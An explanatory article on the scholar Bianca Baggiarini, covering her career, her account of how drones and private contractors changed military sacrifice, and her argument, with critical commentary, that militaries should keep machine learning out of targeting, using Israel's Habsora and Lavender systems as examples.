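# Bianca Baggiarini on military AI, drones and trust in autonomous systems

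## Who is Bianca Baggiarini, and what does she study?

Bianca Baggiarini is a political sociologist at Deakin University in Melbourne, Australia. She studies how war and the societies that wage it change when states hand military work to drones, private contractors and artificial intelligence. Much of her writing is about remote and autonomous systems (RAS), her term for military machines that people operate from a distance or that can act with little human input. In her 2026 book, she argues that drones and contractors have helped governments manage the politics of their own soldiers' deaths. In shorter pieces since 2023, she has argued that militaries should keep machine learning out of targeting, and that more transparent algorithms would not make a decision to go to war more legitimate.

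### Career

Baggiarini took a BA in political science and an MA in sociology at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, then a PhD in sociology at York University in Toronto. Her dissertation, *Drone Warfare and the Governing of Sacrifice* (2017), examines what is left of the ideal of the citizen-soldier, who fights and may die for the nation, once machines face the danger instead. She later wrote a book on the same problem.

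Baggiarini next held two postdoctoral posts in Canberra. From 2019 to 2022 she worked on the ethics of military AI at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. She then moved to the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre at the Australian National University (ANU), where she taught war studies. An ANU course on the conduct of war from the first semester of 2024 gives some idea of what she taught. It began with Sun Tzu and Clausewitz, moved on to air power, nuclear strategy and irregular warfare, and finished with two weeks on war and technology. The week on air power covered the promise of "bloodless victory" from the sky, a theme that also appears in Baggiarini's work on drones. Enthusiasts first made this promise between the world wars, and it has come back periodically since.

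Baggiarini joined Deakin as a lecturer in international relations in 2025, according to her staff page, Deakin University's *Bianca Baggiarini*, and she still works there. The author note to her book, *Governing Military Sacrifice* (2026), gives the same post, and Deakin University's *Governing Military Sacrifice* (2026) announced a seminar on the book for 22 July 2026. Two older profiles, ANU's *Bianca Baggiarini* and The Conversation's *Bianca Baggiarini*, are out of date and still list her as a lecturer at ANU.

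### Her approach

Baggiarini places her work between international political sociology and critical war, military and security studies. "Critical" here means that scholars try to explain the military's own categories, such as precision, threat and trust, rather than taking them as given, as a defence planner would.

On her Deakin University page, she describes RAS as "an assemblage of sociotechnical practices and ideas". In social theory, an assemblage is a collection of unlike parts that produces its effects only in combination. On this view, an armed drone consists of an airframe and a camera, along with a pilot at a distant base, an analyst watching the video, a legal opinion that permits the strike, and a widespread belief that air strikes are precise. If the legal opinion changes, what the weapon does changes too, even if the aircraft does not.

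She studies these assemblages mainly to explain how the character of war is changing. Military theorists usually distinguish war's nature, which endures, from its character, which changes with technology and society. Students in the ANU course had to argue about this in an assignment on whether war would still be a human activity in 2045.

Her question is easier to understand beside two more familiar ones. Suppose an air force buys software that marks vehicles in drone video as hostile. An engineer asks whether it works, including how often it marks the wrong truck and what happens in smoke or when the enemy jams the link. Zena Assaad, an engineer at ANU, does this kind of research. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, describes Assaad's field as the safety of human-machine teaming and the certification of autonomous and AI systems. A lawyer asks whether the air force may legally use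 the software. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, treat such reviews as part of how Australia governs military AI.

Baggiarini would instead ask how officials justified buying the same software, who is accountable for a strike to which a pilot, an analyst and a program each contributed, and whether the public in whose name the air force fights still notices that there is a war. These questions would remain open even if the software passed the engineer's tests and the lawyer's review. Her kind of analysis cannot establish whether the software marks the right trucks. But some of her claims, especially about targeting, depend on how machine learning performs, and the engineers' evidence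 can support or weaken those claims.

The division of labour is also less clear than it used to be, because technical programs now address ethical questions. UNSW won a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under a program that aims to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations (UNSW, 2025). Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra leads the project. The program is supposed to rate a system's "ethical readiness" alongside its technical ability. If Baggiarini is right that ethical effects come from the whole assemblage, a score for the machine covers only one part of it. This limit doesn't rule out using the score, but it is a reason to be careful about what a good score would justify.

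Her interest in trust has the same origin. Her old ANU profile lists among her research topics the role of "trust discourse" in debates about military AI, meaning how people talk about trusting these systems and what effect that talk has. McFarland points out in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that legal discussions usually focus instead on whether human operators can exert appropriate control over AI. Soldiers need to trust a system to the extent that they cannot check or steer it, so a call for more trust can amount to a call for accepting less control. Whether it does in a given case is a sociological question, because it depends on who is asking and for what.

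The book combines interviews and what she calls Foucauldian discourse analysis, a method named after the French philosopher Michel Foucault that examines how official and everyday language makes some actions seem normal and others unthinkable. According to Deakin University, the interviewees include drone pilots, soldiers, veterans and defence professionals, and ANU's profile adds that she spoke to both advocates and critics of drones. This kind of evidence is good for finding out how people inside the system understand and justify their work. It is weaker for explaining why governments first bought drones, because people often make a policy's history sound simpler than it was.

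### Terms

Most of the disagreement about military AI turns on how much of a decision stays with a person, and the vocabulary reflects this.

RAS is the widest term, covering everything from drones with a human pilot to weapons that need none. Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war are currently the most visible example. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites an estimate linking them to 70 percent of the war's casualties. Soldiers steer many of these drones by hand over a video link, so the estimate doesn't measure autonomy.

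Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and automated systems that work together. Drones are an example, although they are often misleadingly called "unmanned". A drone flies and films, but it relies on people to interpret the footage and make decisions. *Traffic in the Air* (2024), a working paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, lists the people a drone operation needs: ground and maintenance crews, managers of the network and data links, and those who authorise lethal attacks.

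A decision-support system is software that gives predictions or recommendations to people, who still make the decision. One example is Habsora, which the Israel Defense Forces have reportedly used to find bombing targets in Gaza. Baggiarini discussed it in a December 2023 article in The Conversation, *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza*. Decision-support systems can also be used for purposes other than targeting. The Australian Army Research Centre discusses AI-enabled planning, and Baggiarini's conference paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2024) predicts that governments will use such tools in decisions about the resort to force, meaning whether to start or enter a war.

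A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source without further orders. It is meant to destroy equipment, but it may also kill the crew nearby.

With Habsora, unlike the Harpy, a person makes the final choice. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a computer's output without testing it, can make this difference smaller in practice. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza*, reported for TIME that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested bombing targets. Deferring isn't always a mistake, since an officer might have checked a program's suggestions for months and found them sound. But an officer who never checks them has in effect turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, even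 though a person still approves each target.

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and authority to be responsible for a use of force. An officer has this kind of control if they can see the evidence behind a recommended strike, have an hour to question it and can refuse without penalty. If the same officer gets only a map coordinate and half a minute, they still have the authority but lack the understanding and time. *Trust in AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate response, given how quickly AI is advancing and how much of military command it will enter. This seems a fair description of where command is going. It is a less convincing reason to drop the demand when the decision is to kill someone, because such decisions are a small part of what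 headquarters do and the demand was mainly meant for them.

### Current projects

The first of Baggiarini's two current projects is about what she calls "dis-embodied combat" and the future of wartime memory. She asks what is at stake, ethically and politically, when a society tries to get beyond injury and death in war by using technology that saves lives "on our side". She grants that saving those lives is an ethical good "on the surface", and she examines what else changes with it.

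Commemoration is a sensible thing to study, because a war that Australia fought entirely with drones might add no names to the Roll of Honour, the list of the dead at the Australian War Memorial in Canberra, however many people the drones killed. It is unclear what Australians would then gather to remember, or whether they would remember the war at all. Other scholars have been working on the same problem. E-International Relations' *Outsourcing Death, Sacrifice and Remembrance* treats drones, private military companies and special forces together, as ways that societies in the Global North distance themselves from the effects of war. Baggiarini's project has to show that the loss is more than ceremonial, for instance that the public also loses the habit of asking whether a war was worth it. Otherwise, one could reply that a country with fewer names to carve has simply done better, and that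 a poorer memorial culture matters little by comparison.

The second is a joint project on what deterrence strategy Australian policy-makers ought to adopt. Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the attempt would fail or do it more harm than good. The project covers nuclear issues, "tripwires" and the effect of RAS on deterrence theory and practice. The Australian Department of Defence funds it. Deakin University records a grant of A$40,390 to Baggiarini from the department's Strategic Policy Grants Program, under the title *Pathways of Deterrence: Causal Chains of 21st Century Signalling*, running from 12 February 2025 to 15 July 2027. Her own profile dates the whole project to 2024–2027, so it may have begun before she changed universities. The grant is hardly enough to make her dependent on the military, but it is relevant to readers of her criticism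 of military AI.

The department has reason to want such work. *Deterrence, Escalation and Strategic Stability* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, warned that Australia no longer has a strong grasp of deterrence, though it was a leader in thinking about it half a century ago.

The tripwire connects this project to her older work on soldiers' deaths. A tripwire is a small force that a state stations where an attacker would have to go through it. The textbook case is the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Moscow knew that if those troops were killed, Washington, London and Paris would find it very hard to stay out of the war. A tripwire deters because human lives are at risk. If a state replaces the garrison with drones, an attacker destroys only equipment, and the state is under much less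 pressure to respond. At least one real incident fits this argument. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

That episode can support opposite conclusions. Machines make a poor tripwire, which weakens deterrence but also lets a president absorb a loss without starting a war. In her article for The Conversation, Baggiarini herself worries about signalling. Deterrence theory assumes that humans send and read the signals, and she thinks complex, distributed systems operating at high speed may make it harder to show one's intentions or interpret an adversary's, particularly once a conflict is escalating.

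### Main publications

Her published work starts with private military contractors, takes in drones by 2015 and reaches AI in 2023.

- 2013: *Private War, Private Suffering, and the Normalizing Power of Law*, a chapter in *Gendered Perspectives on Conflict and Violence: Part A* (Emerald).
- 2014: *Re-Making Soldier-Citizens: Military Privatization and the Biopolitics of Sacrifice*, in *St Antony's International Review*.
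- 2015: *Drone warfare and the limits of sacrifice*, in the *Journal of International Political Theory*. It uses Foucault to challenge René Girard, the French theorist who held that violence and the sacred are inseparable.
- 2015: *Military Privatization and the Gendered Politics of Sacrifice*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection on gender and private military security that Eichler (2015) edited.
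- 2017: *Drone Warfare and the Governing of Sacrifice*, her doctoral dissertation at York University.
- 2018: *The (non) event of state terror*, with Sean Rupka, in *Critical Studies on Terrorism*.
- 2023: *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza. Is this the future of war?*, for The Conversation.
- 2024: *Algorithmic war and the dangers of in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation*, in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*.
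- 2026: *Governing Military Sacrifice: Drones, Privatization, and the Future of War* (University of Toronto Press).

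## What have drones and private contractors done to military sacrifice?

Baggiarini argues that drones and private contractors have let governments fight without asking many of their own citizens to die, and that this has weakened one of the reasons people at home used to care about a war. She uses "military sacrifice" to refer to the public meaning of a soldier's death or injury as an offering to the nation. Her 2017 dissertation combined her earlier work on contractors with her work on drones, and the 2026 book builds on it.

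### From the citizen-soldier to the contractor

For much of European history rulers fought with hired armies, and few people thought that a dead mercenary had given his life for the nation. Baggiarini traces the change to the French Revolution, when sovereignty passed from the king to the people and a mass draft sent them to defend it. Dying in uniform became the highest act of citizenship, and the state owed soldiers something in return, such as a pension, medical care and a day of remembrance. In her account, this bargain peaked after the Second World War, when the GI Bill of 1944 gave American veterans hospitals, cheap mortgages and money for college.

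The Vietnam War damaged the bargain. Some conscripts deserted or shot their officers, the evening news showed the war, and the United States lost. It ended the draft in 1973. According to Baggiarini, the war left politicians of both parties with a lasting casualty aversion, an unwillingness to accept deaths among their own troops. The Gulf War of 1991, in which few Americans died, seemed to show that technology could keep those deaths low. Military planners then pursued what they called the Revolution in Military Affairs, which meant a smaller professional force with precision weapons, sensors and fast networks.

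A government that wants to fight without losing soldiers can use contractors or machines instead. By 2007 contractors outnumbered American troops in Iraq, and in 2016 there were 28,626 of them in Afghanistan alongside 9,800 troops. They do not count towards official troop limits, and the Pentagon had no reliable record of how many had died. Malte Riemann and Norma Rossi, whose chapter for E-International Relations builds on Baggiarini's 2014 and 2015 articles, show why it matters that contractors are left out of the count. In late summer 2004, the Bush administration came under heavy pressure when news broke that American deaths in Iraq had passed 1,000. The total including contractors had passed 1,000 long before.

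Drones are the second option. One of the twenty people Baggiarini interviewed explained their appeal by saying that if the enemy shoots down ten drones, only the finance people are upset, but ten dead soldiers make the front page.

It is less clear that governments adopted contractors and drones for this reason. In the dissertation, Baggiarini avoids causal claims and describes correlation and "congruent effects". Deakin University's summary of the book sounds firmer, calling the two "related or parallel measures to exercise control over the politics of sacrifice". That claim needs evidence of what officials wanted, and there are more practical explanations for drones. They can circle for a day, which a pilot can't, and an investigative journalist told Baggiarini that surveillance makes up 99 percent of what they do. The evidence for this motive is stronger with contractors. A veteran who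 had worked as one said that the army would need a draft to find that many people, and American politicians have wanted to avoid a draft since Vietnam.

### Demanding sacrifice and denying it

Baggiarini explains the pressure on governments with two ideas from Foucault. Sovereign power is the right to kill, which a king uses when he executes a criminal or orders his subjects into battle. Biopolitical power is the management of life, through vaccination, sanitation and birth statistics, for example, to make the population healthy and productive. Modern states have both, and the two conflict in war because the state has to risk the lives of the same citizens it has promised to keep alive.

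In Foucault's summary, the old sovereign could take life or let live, while modern power makes live and lets die. Baggiarini splits the modern pair, using "make live" for biopolitical power and "let die" for sovereign power. She can then describe drone war as making American soldiers live and letting the people under the aircraft die. But firing a missile at someone is killing them, so Foucault's older phrase, "take life," fits better.

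The result is what she calls the paradox of sacrifice, in which governments both demand sacrifice and deny it. Her best example is the American defence strategy of January 2012. President Obama's introduction opens by thanking the troops for their "extraordinary sacrifices". The strategy then favours special operations forces and unmanned systems, so that fewer soldiers will face such sacrifices. Described this way, it is hardly a paradox, because a government can honour its dead and rightly want fewer of them. It becomes a problem when officials use the honour to protect a policy.

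### The raid in Yemen

The dissertation's opening example is a raid on a village in rural Yemen on 29 January 2017, nine days into Donald Trump's presidency. American special forces went there to collect intelligence, and Trump had approved the raid over dinner with his inner circle. Drones flying lower than usual apparently alerted the villagers, and the troops ran into landmines and heavy gunfire. Villagers said that helicopters fired on houses and on people running away. Baggiarini reports that the raid killed 25 civilians, nine of them children under 13. One American died, the Navy SEAL William "Ryan" Owens, and the military lost a $70 million aircraft.

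Sean Spicer, Trump's press secretary, called the raid a success and said that anyone who disagreed did a disservice to Owens's life. Another spokesman said Owens had made "the ultimate sacrifice". Owens's father, Bill, refused to meet the president and told him not to hide behind his son's death to prevent an investigation. He said the United States had used only missiles and drones in Yemen for two years because no target there was worth one American life.

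Baggiarini reads the language of sacrifice as turning a question about policy into one about respect. If honouring Owens meant calling the raid a success, it also meant accepting the villagers' deaths. This seems right. The father's remark supports the other half of her paradox, since he assumed that Americans no longer had to die in places like Yemen.

The example is awkward for her wider conclusion that sacrifice used to act as a check on violence and that its decline has removed the check. In this case, the talk of sacrifice protected the people who had ordered the violence. She does say that historically it worked both ways. But the person who challenged the White House was a bereaved father who rejected the official story, as Cindy Sheehan had after her son died in Iraq. A better version of the argument might be that drones remove the people with the most standing to object, because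 a crashed drone leaves no bereaved parents to challenge a president.

The raid also killed 25 civilians, far more than a typical air strike. According to the reporting she cites, more than 182 strikes in Yemen by drones and manned jets killed 815 people, 134 of them civilians, which is less than one civilian per strike. Strike counts probably miss some civilians, and one botched raid is a poor sample. Still, these numbers are no evidence that Yemenis would be safer if American soldiers shared the risk.

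### Publicity, surplus and embodiment

Baggiarini argues that contractors and drones disrupt sacrifice along three themes.

"Publicity" means that a death becomes a sacrifice only when a public recognises it as one. Contracting makes death and injury private matters for families and companies. Baggiarini's longest example is a woman who said that colleagues had drugged and raped her while she worked in Iraq for the contractor KBR. Her contract required private arbitration, with no public record, and she spent fifteen months in it before she could sue. A jury found for KBR in 2011, but by then her case had become public and had helped persuade Congress to stop the military from hiring companies that force such claims into arbitration.

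"Surplus" is the political value that remains after a soldier's death, which a state can use to tell citizens who they are. Ronald Reagan did this at the Tomb of the Unknowns in 1988, when he linked the dead to God, freedom and the nation's duty to remember. A contractor's death has little of this value. The veteran who mentioned the draft had served in Iraq as a soldier, then went to Afghanistan as a contractor because he was about to lose his house. Officials would have called his death a sacrifice if he had died as a soldier, although he saw more combat as a contractor.

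Baggiarini goes further and says that contractors cannot sacrifice for the nation, since they work for pay and come from many countries. This is too strong, because soldiers also work for pay and a state can honour whomever it likes. Russia, for example, recruited convicts through the Wagner mercenary company to fight in Ukraine, and in March 2023 it extended its laws against "discrediting" the army to cover such volunteers. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Baggiarini says that the meaning of a contractor's death depends on competing accounts of it, which is a more defensible view.

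"Embodiment" is the exposure of the soldier's own body. In the traditional picture, which Baggiarini takes partly from the legal scholar Paul Kahn, both sides on a battlefield can kill and be killed, whereas a drone crew in Nevada can kill without that risk. This difference still mattered in 2013, when the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators and others who affected combat from afar. Veterans objected that it would rank above the Bronze Star, and the Pentagon cancelled it within about two months.

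Yet the crews do suffer. A military study that Baggiarini cites found that drone pilots had mental health disorders at about the same rate as pilots who flew in combat. One interviewee, who had worked on the network that processes drone intelligence, said that other airmen dismissed the work as playing video games. People made allowances for her when she came back from an overseas deployment, but not for drone crews, who went home every night.

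### What the interviews can support

Baggiarini interviewed people in the United States, Canada and Europe by phone or Skype between late 2013 and early 2017. She found them by emailing strangers, approaching speakers at industry conferences and asking interviewees to suggest others. She spoke to practitioners, including drone lobbyists, consultants and former officers, and to critics, who were veterans, activists and two whistleblowers. She reached many of the veterans through an anti-war veterans' organisation. The critics were usually glad to talk, but many practitioners ignored her or said no.

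Baggiarini was as interested in how people spoke as in what they told her. When asked what a drone is, advocates tended to describe a simple object, such as a model aeroplane or a flying robot that collects data, while critics described an organisation. One critic said that a patrol of three or four aircraft involves 186 people. Advocates talked about efficiency, precision and saving lives, by which they mostly meant American lives, whereas critics talked about trauma. The woman who had worked on the intelligence network said she believed she had lost part of her humanity through her time in the drone program.

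The contrast is interesting, but the sampling limits what it can show. People who join an anti-war group or become whistleblowers have already reached a view about the war, so the interviews can't show how common their feelings are among drone crews. The two groups also had different jobs, and a lobbyist has a commercial reason to make a drone sound like a toy aeroplane, regardless of how casualty aversion has changed the culture.

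### More violence, less visible

In her dissertation, Baggiarini calls the outcome "non-sacrificial war", meaning violence that a state carries out in its citizens' name without needing them to offer themselves for sacrifice. She concludes that this violence has increased, that people at home see less of it, and that it has therefore lost its meaning. As evidence of the increase, she cites 563 strikes, largely by drones, under Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush.

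A count of strikes is a poor measure of violence. Bush also invaded Iraq, and that war killed far more people than Obama's 563 strikes. Baggiarini's argument depends on what Obama would have done without drones. Drones may have reduced the killing if he would otherwise have sent troops or bombers, but they added to it if he would have done nothing. Bill Owens's remark about Yemen supports her argument because it suggests that Obama would sometimes have done nothing, but the dissertation doesn't establish how often.

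Baggiarini uses the term "speakable invisibility" to describe how anyone can look up figures on drone strikes without the war touching their lives. An interviewee old enough to remember the Second World War described ration cards and half-painted headlights, which gave everybody the sense of being in it together. Nothing like that happened at home during the drone campaigns. In north-west Pakistan, by contrast, researchers from New York University and Stanford reported in 2012 that residents lived in constant fear of the aircraft they could hear overhead.

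Governments could hide wars before they had armed drones. In 1969, Richard Nixon kept the bombing of Cambodia secret even though the B-52s had crews. Drones make concealment easier mainly because there is no pilot for the enemy to capture and no family to notify.

The dissertation's last chapter was "Non-Sacrificial War", while the last chapter of *Governing Military Sacrifice* is "Anti-social War". The new term shifts the emphasis from what is missing from a soldier's death to what is missing among citizens, for whom war is no longer something their society does together. According to Deakin University, Baggiarini argues that this "anti-social" kind of conflict makes it harder to criticise war and to prevent it from breaking out. This claim is more ambitious, and also more useful because one could look for prevention in the historical record.

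### The duty to spare soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues the other side most directly in *Moral Predators* (2010). He says it is wrong to order someone to take an unnecessary risk of death, even for a good purpose. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person, a commander should send the robot. By the same reasoning, he argues, if a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a manned aircraft, the military has a duty to use the drone.

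Strawser's argument is very hard to reject for a single mission, and Baggiarini doesn't really try to. She says she is not calling for needless killing. But his argument starts from an attack that is already justified, while she worries about how a society decides which attacks are justified when it has nothing to lose. Both could be right, because a drone may be the better choice for every mission in a war that the public would have rejected if its own soldiers had been at risk.

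If drones have removed a check on war, the sensible remedy is to build another, such as a vote in the legislature before a campaign of strikes begins, or a public account of everyone the strikes kill. Losing that check wouldn't justify putting soldiers in more danger so that voters pay attention, because that would use their lives as a warning signal.

### When publics accept casualties

Baggiarini's account also depends on how citizens react to deaths. John Mueller's classic work on Korea and Vietnam found that American support for each war fell by about 15 percentage points whenever casualties rose tenfold, which looks like simple casualty aversion. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler challenged this interpretation in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009). Using polls and survey experiments, they found that Americans' tolerance for casualties depended on whether they thought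 the war was right and, above all, on whether they expected it to succeed.

This only partly undercuts Baggiarini's argument. She notes that casualty aversion rises when the public doubts a war's legitimacy, and that the enormous losses of the Second World War seemed acceptable because people thought the cause was just. But it does change her account of Vietnam. If publics will bear losses in wars they expect to win, then Vietnam didn't leave Americans with a fixed intolerance of military deaths. Drones would be most attractive to a government fighting a war with no clear route to victory, such as the long campaign against al-Qaeda.

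It also changes how casualties act as a check on war. *A Theory of War, Casualties, and Politics* (2025) treats citizens' deaths as a factor in how democracies start, conduct and end wars, a connection Baggiarini's argument relies on. But if expected success matters most, deaths mainly turn people against wars that are going badly. An unjust war that is going well could kill many soldiers and still keep public support.

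### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the strongest challenge to the idea that drones take soldiers' bodies off the battlefield. The war has caused enormous casualties, and the Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that drones play a part in most of them. Ukraine has also relied heavily on citizen-soldiers. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and since 2022 it has held a minute's silence every morning for the dead.

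In Ukraine, both sides have drones, and many of the operators work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. American crews could fly drones over Yemen from the safety of Nevada because nobody in Yemen could strike Nevada. So much of the effect that Baggiarini attributes to the technology came from distance and from fighting an enemy that couldn't strike back. Her dissertation is about Western governments in the war on terror, and Ukraine doesn't refute what it says about them, but it does make those campaigns a risky guide to the future of war. In her book, according to its summary, Baggiarini asks whether that future may lie in "a return to the past", and a war of trenches and conscripts could well count as one.

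Russia raises a different problem for Baggiarini, who explains the management of sacrifice by governments' unwillingness to lose soldiers. The Russian government has managed sacrifice by offering recruits large signing bonuses, compensating the families of the dead, recruiting infantry from prisons and keeping its casualty figures secret. But it has used these measures to keep fighting while losing soldiers in very large numbers.

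## Should militaries trust AI to choose targets?

Baggiarini argues that militaries should not trust AI to choose targets, at least for now. In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, she wrote in The Conversation that machine learning algorithms are "best kept separate from targeting practices". Her main example was Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), a system the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had reportedly used to find places to bomb, link them to Hamas operatives and estimate how many civilians would die. She objects that such systems leave too little room for ethical deliberation, sort people into disputed categories, revive a promise of precision that went unfulfilled in earlier wars, and encourage people to defer to machines.

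Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed Habsora, and the IDF gave it an early trial during eleven days of fighting in Gaza in 2021. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for NPR, describes several programs that collect and sort intelligence, probably including phone messages, satellite images and drone footage. Habsora then recommends a target, such as a rocket launcher or a command post, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on to the forces. According to the IDF, this allows precise attacks with "minimal harm to those not involved".

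Outsiders know little about how well any of this works. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, doubted early in the war that Habsora could do everything that reporters and the IDF described. To do so, it would have to weigh unreliable information from many sources, produce a finished target and predict the civilian deaths, which would make it far more advanced than any other army's system. He thought it more likely that the software flagged patterns and that people created the targets. Baggiarini's objections would mostly still apply if he is right, because an analyst can trust a highlighted building too much, as well as a finished target.

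### Speed

Baggiarini explains the appeal of speed with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which comes from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out, then starts again because the situation has changed. If he gets through the loop faster than his opponent, the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. Applied to a whole army, the model makes deliberation look like delay, and Baggiarini asks where that leaves room for ethics. The attitude she describes also appears in the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022), which introduces its plans for decision-making with a quotation that calls the human decision-maker the slowest element.

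Her evidence that AI has sped up targeting is weaker. She cites a former head of the IDF, who said that analysts might produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while Habsora could produce 100 a day. That would be 730 times as fast. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told NPR that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Habsora and its related programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his figures, the programs are only 50 to 120 times as fast.

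The figure of 50 a year also makes more sense as the work of one team, which is how Mimran put it. It can't be the output of the whole IDF. Brumfiel reported that the IDF struck 1,500 targets in 2021, of which about 200 came from Habsora. At 50 a year, people would have needed 26 years to find the other 1,300. Bombing also sped up much less than target production. In the first ten weeks of the 2023 war, the IDF struck more than 22,000 targets, a little over twice the daily rate of 2021.

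A better argument about speed is that it could let a bombing campaign last longer. Sylvia mentions that in earlier conflicts, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks. That shortage limited how long the bombing could go on, and software that keeps adding targets removes the limit. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call went further and accused the IDF of using Habsora to manufacture targets so that it could keep bombing. NPR did not verify the accusation.

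Faster software may not leave less time to think. If a program does a week's sorting in an hour, analysts could spend the rest of the week on judgement. Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day. They have two hours for each target if they must review 100 a day, but only twelve minutes if they must review 1,000. The time available therefore depends on how many targets their commanders want. A launcher that is about to fire may justify a quick decision, but reviewers can take longer over an apartment building because it won't move.

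Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the IDF used another program, Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male. The IDF replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If Abraham's sources are right, Baggiarini's fear came true because commanders accepted a 20-second check. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the tempo of war to exceed what humans can manage. Until then, armies can usually choose to go slower.

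### Who counts as a combatant

As Baggiarini describes it, machine learning identifies combatants by their resemblance to people already labelled as enemy fighters. A program learns patterns from those people and may give the same label to anyone similar enough. This can go badly wrong even when the program is accurate by ordinary standards.

Take an invented town of 10,000 people, 200 of them combatants, and a program that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly.

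| Invented example | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilians | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The program flags 1,160 people, but only 180 of them, about 16 percent, are combatants. Civilians outnumber combatants by so much that a small error rate among civilians produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

A human analyst with the same error rate would do just as badly if she judged the whole town. But analysts usually start with people they have some reason to suspect. If she looked at 400 suspects, half of them combatants, she would flag 180 combatants and 20 civilians, so 90 percent of the people she flagged would be combatants. The program is attractive because it can screen everyone, but much of the danger comes from using it that way.

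So a claim that a system is "90 percent accurate" means little unless we know what the 90 percent refers to. Abraham reported that the IDF checked a sample of Lavender's results and found that about 90 percent of the people it marked belonged to militant groups. That is far better than the 16 percent in the invented town, but it would still leave about 3,700 mistakes among the 37,000 people Lavender had reportedly marked.

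These calculations assume that somebody knows who the combatants are. Baggiarini's deeper objection is that the difference between a combatant and a civilian is rarely self-evident, and that people dispute the categories themselves. Under international law, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about when that participation begins and ends. One of Abraham's sources complained that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". More computing power can't correct such a label, because the program is accurately reproducing somebody's decision about whom to count. Rupert Barrett-Taylor and Gavin Wilde argue more generally in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025) that armies increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of the enemy.

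The training data can also be lopsided. According to a report on the 2021 trial that Brumfiel cites, Habsora had plenty of examples of targets but none of the candidates that analysts had rejected, because the IDF hadn't kept them. A program trained this way has very few examples of suspicious evidence that turned out to have an innocent explanation.

Baggiarini accepts that computer vision works better where concepts are objective and stable. This suggests that her proposed rule could be narrowed to let a program look for tanks and rocket launchers but not for people. But an object that is easy to recognise may not be a lawful target. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. Their algorithms directed them at fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone went off course and killed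 three civilians who were running for shelter. An army's fuel canister looks much like a commuter's, and Moffett thinks that treating all of them as targets was probably a war crime.

### The promise of precision

Militaries have promised before that better technology would spare civilians. Baggiarini points to the civilian deaths of the war on terror, and later investigations support her. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition admitted. Many such deaths came from strikes that hit where they were aimed. In August 2021, an American drone crew hit the car it was following in Kabul. Analysts had mistaken the driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber, and the missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

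The argument that AI could reduce mistakes of this kind is reasonable. Software doesn't panic or get tired, and it can check far more information before a strike than an analyst can. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and a headquarters had received the coordinates before the crew opened fire, but nobody there noticed the match. A simple program would have flagged it. Machine learning could go further, for instance by detecting children in drone video.

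Baggiarini's rule would apparently exclude these uses too, which seems a mistake. Wrongly flagging a problem with a strike usually causes a delay, which can endanger troops under fire, but wrongly proposing a strike gets people killed. An army could therefore use machine learning to reject targets but not to suggest them.

Precision also doesn't determine how many deaths a commander is willing to cause. Baggiarini notes that Habsora's estimate of civilian casualties can't establish whether a strike is ethical or legal. Twelve expected civilian deaths might be acceptable in a strike on a command post that is directing an attack, but indefensible in a strike on a junior fighter asleep at home. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI audio tool to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The strike killed him and, according to the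 monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. The tool helped find Biari, but officers judged that killing him was worth the civilian deaths.

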